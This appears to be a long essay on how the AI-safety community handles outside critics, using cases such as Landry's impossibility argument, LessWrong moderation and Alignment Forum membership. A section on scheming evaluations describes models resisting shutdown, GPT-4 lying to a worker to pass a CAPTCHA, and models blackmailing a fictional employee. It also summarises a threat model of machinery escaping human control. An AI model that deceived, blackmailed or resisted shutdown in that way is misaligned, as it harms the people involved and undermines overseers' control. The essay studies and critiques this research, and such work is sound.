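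Settling the matter against Mochizuki is harder. Somebody might prove that the two ways of relating the objects never coincide, but if nobody does, he can keep saying that the formalisation needs more time. That excuse is getting weaker. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura says that AI took 11 days to finish a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard had planned to spend five years on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that Mochizuki's papers contain the ideas needed for a valid proof, and that if they do, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody will complete the disputed step in Lean by the end of 2028. If nobody has done so by then, the chance that the papers contain those ideas should fall to about 15 per cent. However, AI can't help much while the argument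 exists only in a few people's heads, and Mochizuki expects the disputed part to need the most human work.

Lean can also check theorems about expected utility, but that wouldn't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo, which is about whether real AI systems will resemble the agents in those theorems. That comes under Buzzard's first question, and no checker can answer it. Mathematicians have recently faced a milder form of this problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a Cambridge team's finding that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the accompanying paper. The team thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

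Predictions about present and near-future AI systems are the best available substitute, but if Yudkowsky's theory seldom predicts what such systems will do, their behaviour can seldom confirm it. He may still be right, as a physicist would have been in rejecting a perpetual-motion machine before anyone had built an engine. But an outsider who can't share his insight has no reason to share his near-certainty, and Ngo, who could follow the argument, wasn't nearly certain either.

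The two disputes are most alike in what a trained newcomer could contribute. Project LANA's members spent more than a year on one step, with an insider on the team and regular answers from Mochizuki, and were still free to report that they couldn't complete it. A similar team for the argument about AI would need people both Yudkowsky and his critics already trusted, and more time than the eight weeks the sceptics had in 2023. It might not reach a verdict either, but it could try to write down the one claim that, if true, would make the rest of the argument follow, and say whether anyone had been able to support it.

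## Deciding which outsiders to answer when time is short

Project LANA spent more than a year on one step of one mathematician's argument. Few outsiders will get that much attention, and the researcher at the talk can't offer it to everyone who writes to him afterwards. He has to leave most of them unanswered, but he can do that without claiming they are mistaken.

Lack of time is reason enough to leave an objection unanswered, but calling it wrong requires a reason based on what it says. SocArXiv, an online archive for social science papers, openly declined papers for lack of time. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it paused submissions about AI in November 2025 to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy. For about three months it turned away papers on AI models and the future of AI, so an author whose paper was returned learned nothing about whether it was right.

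"You lack the context" sounds like a judgement on the objection, but insiders can say it about an essay they haven't read. "I haven't read this and don't intend to" is ruder but more honest, and it leaves the objection open for someone else to answer.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 outsiders a year send arguments to the researcher's organisation and two of the arguments are valuable. A full reading takes three hours, and the reader always recognises a valuable argument. A first screening takes ten minutes but is less reliable. A lenient screener passes 90 per cent of the valuable submissions and 30 per cent of the rest, while a strict one passes 50 per cent and 5 per cent.

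| Policy | Full readings a year | Hours a year | Valuable submissions missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything in full | 200 | 600 | 0 |
| Lenient screening | 61 | 217 | 0.2 |
| Strict screening | 11 | 66 | 1 |

Lenient screening takes 151 more hours than strict screening and finds 0.8 more valuable submissions, or about 190 hours for each extra one. Reading everything takes another 383 hours and finds only 0.2 more, or about 1,900 hours for each, which is roughly a year of full-time work. So the organisation should screen leniently if it thinks a good outside argument is worth more than five weeks of a researcher's time, and it should hardly ever read everything.

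The strict screener loses half the valuable work, yet only one of the 189 rejected submissions is valuable. Each submission had a 1 in 100 chance of being valuable before screening, and a rejected one still has a chance of about 1 in 190. The organisation can reasonably stop reading at that point, but it has learned very little about any particular submission. It has learned even less about whether the submission is correct, since a correct argument may only repeat what everyone knows, and a mistaken one may be valuable if nobody has yet worked out where it goes wrong.

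The right threshold also depends on how many people write in. If AI becomes a popular subject and submissions rise to 2,000, but still only two are valuable, lenient screening takes about 2,140 hours and strict screening about 640. The organisation may have to screen more strictly even though its opinion of outsiders hasn't changed.

### Landry's impossibility argument

Forrest Landry, whom few people in AI safety had heard of, argues that nobody can ever make artificial general intelligence safe in the long run. His main collaborator is Remmelt, the programme coordinator of AI Safety Camp. Remmelt at first disliked the ambiguous prose and the confidence of Landry's draft. He accepted the argument after months of questions, including a three-hour call, and complained on LessWrong that safety researchers weren't listening to it properly.

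Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that he had done some light reading and would not go deeper. He had followed a link to an essay in which Landry claims that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning such a system is "100% impossible". Landry compares his method to Galois theory, which explains why some equations have no general formula for their solutions, and to Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof. Christiano knew both and said he would welcome an argument of that kind, but he couldn't find one in the essay. He also couldn't find a definition of one of its terms, "IM triple", there or through Google, and the essay gave no link to a fuller version. He thought its point about the unpredictable effects of a system that changes its surroundings applied equally to having a child. He concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider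 this writing to be crankery", though he allowed that this might reflect a blind spot in that community. He thought the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

Most of this justifies not reading on, but it is much weaker evidence that Landry's conclusion is false, and "crankery" is a strong word to use in public after a light reading. The remark about having a child, however, disputes a step in the argument, and the collaborator was able to give an answer that people can assess without special background. Artificial hardware needs conditions that people can't survive, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, whereas a child needs the same conditions as its parents.

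In this dispute, the outsiders were the ones who said the other side lacked background. The collaborator blamed inferential distance. He said each of his seven summaries (Remmelt later put the count at more than ten) had needed a lot of personal explanation before even a few patient readers understood it. He told anyone who wanted a short, precise summary that this was "not going to work", and recommended taking months instead.

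The engineer's four questions are useful here too. Christiano could learn what he was missing (Landry's way of defining concepts) and where to find it (hundreds of dense pages). The reading would take months, and nobody could tell him beforehand which of his objections it would defeat, apart from the one about having a child. Landry replied that Gödel's work would have failed the same test, since it was hard and needed a new language. Gödel's work was hard, but he had published a complete proof that a doubtful mathematician could check line by line, whereas Christiano complained that he couldn't find Landry's proof.

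Landry also said he chose the "100%" wording because he expected it to provoke certain people, which would help him identify those who cared more about social signals than about reasoning. This defence is self-sealing, because Christiano had an ordinary reason to object to the wording (such certainty requires a very clear argument), yet on Landry's account his objection counted against him.

The collaborator had a better complaint about double standards. Christiano had once written that it "feels" as though it should be possible to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment, and nobody had demanded a proof. Insiders do let one another work from hunches like this. But Christiano had offered his view as a hunch, while Landry claimed to be certain that alignment is impossible. The lack of a proof that alignment is possible isn't enough to establish that claim.

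### Explaining neglect by bias

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the collaborator listed biases that might explain the cool reception, including the bandwagon effect, attachment to the status quo and belief bias (judging an argument's logic by whether one finds its conclusion believable). One commenter answered that either side can offer such explanations, which makes a list of biases a fully general counterargument. The insiders' biases could explain why they neglect Landry's work if it is a great advance, and its supporters' biases could explain their confidence if it is worthless.

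The commenter also thought it a bad sign to argue at length with the referee while promising that the work's value would become clear only after arduous study. This seems right, though it isn't decisive. Suppose four in five worthless theories come with a demand for arduous study, and one in five valuable ones do too, because some good arguments are long. The demand would then lower a 1 in 100 chance that the work is valuable to about 1 in 400. It would take several more signs like this to justify calling the work worthless.

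The commenter also said that a community's threshold for attention is mostly fixed, so people who want attention have to meet it even if it is too high. Landry can act on this advice, but it gives insiders no reason to think they have set their threshold correctly.

### The argument in plainer terms

The collaborator later changed his approach. He stopped using the word "proof", which readers had taken to mean a mathematical proof. He accepted that it was too much to expect alignment researchers to check the argument in Landry's own framework, and said several people should translate it into terms the researchers already used. Remmelt also directs readers to a later presentation, *The Control Problem*.

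In the plainer version, AI machinery that could do all its own upkeep would no longer depend on human workers. Some variants would maintain and spread themselves better than others, so over time the machinery would come to serve its own needs, in conditions that people can't survive. Only control systems could prevent this, and the argument holds that none could detect and correct enough of the harmful effects.

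A commenter who had called the arguments crankery now addressed them directly. The commenter had skimmed a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics and could not make sense of it, and had found about 50 pages of his other writing reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. The commenter asked why failures should build up until everybody dies, when people and machines in a semiconductor factory notice errors and correct them. The collaborator replied that a factory can't be too dangerous to people because it needs them to run and supply it, and that self-sufficient machinery would not have that limit. The commenter also doubted that an argument from natural selection could support 99 per cent confidence in extinction, since people may be able to arrange for harmless systems to do better than harmful ones.

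This exchange was far more useful than the first. It also identified the weakest part of the argument, the claim that control systems must fail. Landry was working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of that claim. The commenter expected their paper to start from assumptions too strong to settle anything about real AI systems, but didn't expect it to be crankery.

They still disagreed about Christiano. The collaborator would have accepted a reply saying that Christiano had no time to assess the argument, was relying on rules of thumb that usually work, and thought somebody else might find it worth reading. The commenter asked what else Christiano could have done, since someone who sees several warning signs doesn't have to stay "radically uncertain" until he has read 517 pages of metaphysics. But Christiano could have said, without using the word "crankery", that he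 had read one essay and that the work was probably not worth his time.

### How LessWrong screens newcomers

LessWrong had to choose a threshold for approving posts in spring 2023, when AI was in the news and many newcomers were arriving to discuss it. In *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator says that the right balance between letting in bad posts and rejecting good ones depends on volume. The moderator rates posts from 0 for spam to 7 for the work of the very best researchers. The site had been approving posts from level 2 upwards, which were earnest or reasonably well written. The new threshold would be somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and might go higher if many more people came. A threshold of 4 would exclude beginners' questions.

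*LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* says that posts about AI would face closer scrutiny because there were so many of them. It tells newcomers to make sure they know instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A moderator proposed that anyone whose post falls short should read for about 16 hours, spend about four more thinking about one open question, and then write again. Twenty hours is a lot to ask of a critic, but at least it is definite. But the moderator had not yet compiled the 16 hours of reading, and admitted that the site's basics were hard to look up.

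The moderators knew they might be shielding themselves from criticism, and conceded in the announcement that there is "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". They thought it fairly reasonable for someone new to AI risk to find the worry foolish. But the site had already received a great many posts saying so, and another would add nothing, so the author was welcome to publish it elsewhere. This is close to declining for lack of time. A draft reply to rejected authors adds that the best way to disagree is to criticise people's reasons for holding a view as well as the view itself.

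One reader, using the engineer's objection as an example, wrote that it was understandable to send away someone who says "we can just unplug it" with a link to the existing discussion. But the reader thought the moderators should make clear that newcomers may challenge the site's basic assumptions. Another reader distinguished people who don't know the basics from people who know them and criticise them, and called the second group's criticism very valuable. The moderator strongly agreed. So the engineer should get past the moderators if she has read the standard answer and says what is wrong with it, provided a busy moderator notices.

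LessWrong moderators review every newcomer's first post or comment and publish what they reject, usually with a reason. *Rejected Content Section*, which announced this policy, lists beginner-level AI material and failure to address earlier discussion among the standard reasons. Authors can message the moderators or dispute a decision publicly on the site. Around that time, a moderator reported rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met the standard. A reader who looked through the rejected posts found many beginners' questions, a good deal of fiction, an article in Chinese and a video message to Yudkowsky, and respected the moderators more afterwards.

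Publishing rejected submissions lets readers act as a second screener. Suppose the organisation in the invented example uses two strict screeners who judge separately, and fully reads anything that either of them passes. Its work rises from 66 hours to 129, and it misses 0.5 valuable submissions a year instead of 1. Each extra find takes about 126 hours, compared with 190 under lenient screening. But this works only if the two screeners make different mistakes. Readers who check LessWrong's rejects have mostly learned the subject from the same essays as the moderators, so they may well overlook the same good posts.

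By 2026 the moderators were also screening for text written by language models. *A Letter to the Editor*, by a newcomer, expressed surprise at how many posts they had rejected on that suspicion. One reply said the moderators in practice cared about quality and wanted to keep out low-effort posts. Screening for AI authorship is another quick test that does not directly assess whether an argument is sound.

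### Admission to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum sets a much higher standard. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, written in 2021 and still online in late 2026, puts the membership at about 50 to 100. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong to the Forum. Even excellent professional work on alignment isn't enough to qualify, and an invitation is likely only once several members are excited about someone's work.

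In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who studied interpretability, meaning what goes on inside AI models, described applying for membership three times and never getting a reply. Months after first applying, the student learned through a co-author, a member who knew a moderator, that people usually joined by posting on LessWrong. By then the two had written a review of 70 papers for the Forum, but the student couldn't answer comments on it there.

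An administrator apologised and said the trouble with comments was partly a software bug. He explained that members were more like curators than authors, and that the team used applications to help decide whom to invite. Before the Forum opened, researchers almost unanimously said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because open forums are usually so poor. He added that everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and that most academic discussion is far less public.

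The student replied that anyone can in theory get a paper into a conference and discuss it there. The student had found that easier than getting a post onto the Forum. The administrator had a good reason for choosing curators carefully, but it didn't explain why applicants should hear nothing for months. From August 2021 outsiders could submit posts to the Forum directly, although they still needed approval.

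The criteria also favour people whom members already know. *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* lists being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work as one way to get invited. This saves time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that he has to vet strangers who apply to his team, whereas people he already knows are much easier. But it also means that outsiders' work goes unread. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

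### Arguments one cannot refute

Sometimes a person reads an argument, can't find the mistake, and still doesn't believe the conclusion. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends this. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which seemed just as good. He finally got free by reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

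If false arguments on a subject convince Alexander as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change his beliefs. Even if true arguments convince him 90 per cent of the time and false ones 60 per cent, a convincing case for a theory he gave 1 chance in 1,000 raises it only to about 1 in 670. But he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, and that doesn't follow, because his earlier probability wasn't zero.

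The engineer can use the same defence. If she can't find a flaw in the four-step argument about AI, she may say that clever people have often predicted the end of the world and that she can't tell a sound prediction of this kind from an unsound one. A safety researcher who ignores Landry on similar grounds can hardly object. Neither would have shown that the argument they ignored was wrong.

Alexander limits the defence to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. The researcher therefore can't easily use it within his own field. If he can't tell good arguments about AI risk from bad ones, he has no grounds for telling the engineer that she lacks the background to do so.

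It also works only if somebody else is checking. Alexander defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, since many such studies turn out to be wrong, but these doctors rely on institutions to sift the research for them. He is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong. A field can pay for some of this checking, for example through contests for critics, or leave it to chance. If each of 100 researchers has a 2 per cent chance of reading a strange argument properly, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. But if they all accept a prominent colleague's quick dismissal, nobody will read it properly.

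## Signs in a community's record of replies

One exchange rarely shows that a defence is closed to all criticism, because a single poor reply can have an innocent explanation. The researcher at the talk couldn't tell the engineer what in the reading would change her mind, but he may have been tired or bad at explaining. Similarly, if 100 researchers all accept a colleague's quick dismissal of an argument, each of them can still give a decent reason for not having read it. A record of thirty exchanges might show that the defence is closed. Insiders are sometimes tired when people agree with them too, so tiredness wouldn't explain a pattern of poor replies given only to critics.

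Someone could check by counting five things in a community's replies over a year or two. A bad count on any of them could have an innocent explanation, so it is only a reason to look further.

### Five things to count

One sign is how often insiders who tell a critic that she lacks background also tell her what to read. If they rarely do, they may be busy, or they may be writing where everyone knows how to find the introductory material. The auditor should therefore check whether insiders named a text when a critic asked for one, since those who did were only being brief.

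The next thing to count is critics who did the reading and were still told they were uninformed. A record of many conversations will show such cases if the community keeps changing what critics must read. But some people read badly, and they will be overrepresented among critics who return, since those whom the reading satisfied have no reason to come back. It helps to check whether the insider said what the critic had got wrong about the text.

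A community may never ask people who agree with it for the background knowledge it demands of critics. If an hour-long talk convinces a newcomer, probably nobody will tell her to read about instrumental convergence. This is usually harmless, because she isn't asking anyone to change anything and insiders have no time to quiz their supporters. It matters more when something depends on her being informed, such as a job, an invitation to a forum or being counted among the experts who share the community's view, so those are the cases to tally.

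A community may also stop treating members as informed when they change their minds. If insiders quoted someone as an expert in January and she rejects their argument in June, she has not forgotten the subject in between. An auditor can compare what the same people said about her knowledge before and after. They sometimes have good reason to revise their opinion. People who change their minds often leave the field, and their knowledge does go out of date, as Collins found when he gave an old answer about underground detectors. Her reasons for changing her mind may also show that she never understood one of the steps. In that case the community misjudged her while she agreed with it, and should consider how many of its current members it is also misjudging.

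A final sign is that the record contains no objection that changed anything. But members may have revised their views in conversation, before publishing, or without remembering who first made the point. The auditor can ask several members separately which objection last changed a step of the argument, who made it, and what they changed. Small corrections shouldn't count for much. Harms honestly noted that he had misread "RLHF", but this didn't change his view of the danger.

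These signs overlap. Insiders who never accept a returning critic as informed are also unlikely to credit her with changing anything, so the two signs are not independent evidence.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor finds that insiders told 30 critics they lacked background. Twelve of the critics did the reading and came back still objecting. The auditor had decided beforehand to count a critic as accepted as informed if insiders answered the objection without mentioning the critic's background again. By that definition, the insiders accepted none of the 12.

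Seeing no acceptances among 12 returning critics is not enough to show that a community never accepts them. If it accepts a proportion r of returning critics, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^12. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.22, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is about 22 per cent. A community that accepts half of returning critics would produce no acceptances in about one of every 4,000 such audits, while a strict one that accepts a tenth would do so 28 per cent of the time. The auditor would need 59 critics with no acceptances to lower the upper bound to 5 per cent. These figures assume that the decisions were independent. If one moderator made all 12, they provide hardly any evidence about the rest of the community.

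How the record looks also depends on what happened to the other 18 critics. Suppose the auditor writes to them and ten reply that they did the reading and it answered their objection. Then 22 people in all did the reading and it satisfied ten of them, so the insiders were right about nearly half. If all 18 instead say they gave up because nobody would tell them how much reading was enough, the same record looks much worse.

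A strict community might turn away nearly everybody, so to tell it from a closed one, the auditor also needs to look at newcomers who agree. Suppose she finds 12 who did the same reading, and insiders treated nine of them as informed. If the insiders had applied one standard to 24 equally qualified people, the chance that all nine acceptances would go to those who agreed is about 1 in 6,000. If they had accepted only two of the 12, the chance that both would be people who agreed is about 1 in 4, and the record would give little reason to suspect anything except high standards.

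The weak point is the assumption that the newcomers are equally qualified. People sometimes accept an argument because they understand it, so the newcomers who agree may really know it better. The auditor could ask all 24 to summarize the argument and have insiders grade the summaries blind. If seven of the critics pass, she no longer has to rely on the statistics alone, because she can ask by name about seven people whom insiders called uninformed but who understood the argument.

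### Funding, publishing and speed

No such audit of the AI-risk community seems to exist. The available evidence is mostly about insularity, and an insular community can still answer critics well, though it will meet fewer of them.

Celia Ford, writing in Transformer, describes how closely funders and staff in AI safety are connected. Most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about the same risks, since governments have funded little of this research. The largest such donor she discusses is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's study of eleven sceptics. Since January 2024, it has given more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Donors from the same circle fund the main training programmes for new researchers. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and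 has hired people from the AI companies it evaluates as well as from the movement's funding and recruiting organisations.

Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as Ford discloses. So the funding ties extend to one of the community's critics, and they didn't stop her from publishing her criticism. They could still have a less visible effect, because a researcher who doubts the whole argument may never apply for a grant, and the record would then contain no reply to that researcher.

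Many safety researchers also publish where few outsiders will review their work. They post papers online without waiting for a journal, or write for LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons they give him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they don't know how to write papers for those venues, they are too busy, and everyone they want to talk to already works with them. The last reason is the worrying one, because researchers who give it assume they already know who has something useful to say.

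Safety researchers have a better case for speed than that. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers are unpaid, and so many now use ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML, a leading conference, has publicly condemned the practice. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may reasonably prefer a day of comments on LessWrong to a poor review months later. Machine learning researchers outside the safety community also post papers before review, so an auditor should compare safety researchers with them rather than with biologists.

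Speed doesn't explain why the same people criticize a researcher's work each time. A researcher in a hurry has reason to publish first and collect criticism later, but he could still send the draft to one economist and one security engineer on the day he posts it.

Readers replied to Ford on Transformer with several counterexamples. One said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, do publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had so many proposals for a £15 million grant scheme that it could fund only half of those it wanted to. Another called the criticism "a few years out of date", since organisations that once recruited among effective altruists now advertise on LinkedIn. The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Ford reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.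 These replies show that the community is bringing in more people, but that would not make it more open to objections if new people had to agree before they could join.

Her article also suggests an innocent reason why objections have so little visible effect. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that the company held claims about how good AI will be to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A researcher there could change his mind because of a critic and be unable to say so in print.

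### What seventeen insiders said

Insiders make some of the same complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and ended by asking whether the community had made any big mistakes. His write-up, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, reports that eight called the community too insular and four thought its members did not think enough for themselves. Alex Turner, one of the interviewees, worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers.

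Eight of 17 people complained of insularity without being prompted, which is a lot, but they meant several things by it. Two mentioned quarrels with people who study AI's present harms, two wanted more contact with academia, two said that computer scientists ignored other disciplines, and two disliked the jargon. None of them said that the community tells critics they can't understand. Holly Elmore came closest. She suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way and to keep out those they considered stupid. A reader who works in the field replied that this didn't match their experience, but thought the community was still reacting to two decades of being ignored by established scientists.

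Ajeya Cotra criticised the secrecy of some researchers, such as those at MIRI, who withheld results partly because they feared helping developers build more capable AI. That may be a good reason, but if such a researcher tells a critic that she lacks background, she may lack it because he chose not to publish it. McLean's write-up adds that secret results are probably worse, since few people with other perspectives have had the chance to find the mistakes.

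McLean explains that "eight respondents" means at least eight held the view and thought it worth raising, not that the other nine disagreed. He chose people for their seniority and variety of opinion, and because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. In a comment on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, one reader objected that most of the 17 interviewees worked for AI companies or Open Philanthropy, or were close to it. Another noticed that the list of mistakes seemed to come from two camps complaining about each other, with one wanting less theory and less extremism and the other wanting more independence from the companies.

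That division is some evidence that the community isn't closed. Seven of the 17 broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, but two explicitly rejected it, and McLean still counted those two as experts. However, he had sought a range of opinion, so this doesn't show how their colleagues treat them.

The interviews also contain a possible case of the field changing its mind. Nine people thought it had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Four made a similar complaint about its research, but they mostly meant past work and tended to be happier with the number of experiments now. An outside critic who had asked for experiments in 2015 might think she had persuaded the field. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who was among the 17 people interviewed, gave a different explanation, which was that nobody had capable general-purpose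 models to experiment on when much of the theoretical work was done. If he is right, the field changed its methods because such models became available, not because of its critics. To tell which explanation is correct, an auditor would have to find out whether anyone cited the critics when the work changed.

### Whether tight groups make more mistakes

Being insular might not harm a community. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested this in biomedicine in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. As an outside check, they compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with results from a large programme of automated experiments that had measured the same drug-gene pairs. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

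To see whether the organisation of research mattered, they examined 2,493 claims that were supported by more than one paper and gave consistent results in the automated experiments. For each claim, they measured how unevenly its papers were spread among authors. A claim is centralised if a few people wrote most of the papers on it, and decentralised if many people wrote about equally many. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if the least centralised claim had an 80 per cent chance of replicating, the most centralised would have a 59 per cent chance.

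Among claims with many supporting papers, the predicted chance of replication was about 45 per cent higher when the community was decentralised. A widely supported claim from a centralised community had about the same predicted chance as a claim from a single paper. One would expect this if the later papers mostly repeated the first one's mistakes.

Readers would find those mistakes hard to see. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 per cent if they didn't. A reader who counted agreeing papers would therefore be most impressed by groups of papers with shared authors, whose agreement is the weakest evidence.

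The study can't show that centralisation causes the errors, since close-knit groups may choose different claims to work on. It also measured shared authorship, not friendship or common funding. Robots supplied the right answers in the study, but nobody has a comparable source of answers for the argument about losing control of AI. The result applies more naturally to experiments on existing models than to that argument.

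Central figures might also keep outsiders away. Danchev and colleagues cite a suggestion that close groups discourage other researchers from pursuing a claim or reporting what they find. It comes from the economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors, who studied what happens to a field after a star scientist dies. The data from Danchev and colleagues fit this suggestion. Among 295 well-supported claims, those first confirmed by an overlapping team later had much more centralised communities (0.62 on their measure, against 0.40 for the rest). They call this result exploratory. An auditor of AI safety could look for something similar by recording who starts to publish on a question after its leading researcher moves to another one.

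### Chimpanzees and scheming

Research on "scheming" shows more directly how the community answers critics. AI systems scheme if they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Researchers test for this by putting models in situations where deceit or sabotage would be advantageous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these studies, as they stood in mid-2025, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language.

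A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers noted such moments without asking how often they might occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild apes, recorded and counted every exchange. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without knowing it. After he published this, funding for the whole field collapsed. Nobody could plausibly have told Terrace that he lacked background, so a community should be slow to discount members who change their minds.

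Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and think scheming could be a serious danger. They complain that many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models in exaggerated mental terms. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hires a worker online and lies to him to get past a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In other experiments, a model is told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down, or given similarly conflicting instructions, and it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the first result may show confusion rather than a wish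 to survive.

The critics also point out that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of these papers, and that they come from a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a constant risk of groupthink. This argument is weaker than the other four because critics can be biased too, whereas a missing control condition is a fault no matter who left it out. Similar faults also appear outside this community. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI tests of all kinds by Harry Mayne of Oxford and others. The review found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports.

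None of the researchers who study scheming quoted there told the critics they lacked the background. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the paper had lumped his work in with the rest, and could point out that it had praised the controls in his study. Sören Mindermann, who worked on an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reader might think, but wished machine learning researchers had more training in designing experiments. Hubinger, who worked on the same study, welcomed the paper and accepted much of what it said about anecdotes, controls and definitions. But he defended talk of what models want, arguing that a model can play a character who wants things.

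Hubinger did say that the critics had misdescribed one point. They wrote that the blackmail researchers "admit" in supplementary material to having closed off the model's other options. He answered that his team had put the artificial setting "extremely front-and-centre" in its discussion. This is a good correction because anyone can check it against the study. But it doesn't answer the main complaint, because a scenario built to produce blackmail can't show how often a model would attempt it elsewhere. His colleague Aengus Lynch had already told Transformer that he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", to educate people about the risk.

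This exchange looks healthy by the signs an auditor would count, because the researchers answered particular points and conceded some in public. But the critics worked for a government institute at the centre of the field, so it would have been odd to call them uninformed. To learn how the community treats strangers, the auditor would have to find someone who made the same complaints in a first post on LessWrong and read the replies. To learn whether the criticism changed anything, the auditor would have to count how many later studies include proper controls or a harmless version of the same conflict.

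## Rules that keep the reply open to challenge

An audit can show that a community brushes off its critics only after a year or two of this behaviour, but the community can also adopt rules in advance that make it harder. The philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed four conditions for effective criticism, and her reasoning also affects what "missing background" means.

Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that data alone never determine which theory they support. For example, the data may be correlations while the theory is that one thing causes another, so scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. People who all share an assumption tend not to notice it, so they need critics who don't share it. Some of the background an outsider lacks may therefore be assumptions rather than knowledge, and she may be a better critic without them.

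Her conditions are:

1. The community has publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. It takes up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response, instead of merely tolerating dissent.
3. It has public standards, which people outside the community can also use to evaluate its work.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that consensus doesn't come from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters.

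The fourth condition still allows a person's opinion to count for more or less depending on the subject and on their record or training. According to Rolin (2021), Longino's later book *The Fate of Knowledge* calls it "tempered equality", and Lee and Schunn explain that education and intellectual capacity, among other things, temper this equality. The researcher may therefore trust a colleague more than the engineer about gradient descent, but he can't ignore her just because she is an outsider.

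The third condition may have a loophole. Longino says a community need only attend to criticism that affects its goals, so it might dismiss any criticism of the goals themselves as irrelevant. She partly closes this loophole by allowing people to criticise one standard while appealing to others that they aren't questioning at the time.

### Paying for criticism

One rule, based on the first condition, is to say where outsiders can send criticism and who will read it. LessWrong partly does this by publishing its rejections. However, few outsiders will spend weeks on an essay that a moderator may reject, so a prize helps by giving them a reason to try.

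Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays that could influence its views on when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest succeeded a competition with much larger prizes run by the Future Fund, which had since closed. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and announces a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, as another challenge to the foundation's views on AI.

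Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, lists Quintin Pope among the winners, so it paid someone who had publicly disputed much of Yudkowsky's case. This is decent evidence against the idea that the whole community shuts out critics, though Pope was already an insider.

In a comment on the results, Schukraft wrote that he wouldn't interpret the winning essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the essays were more sceptical than the judges, since the contest was for the best challenges. A reader pointed out that the original announcement had listed ways an essay could inform a judge's thinking, including by changing the judge's central estimate.

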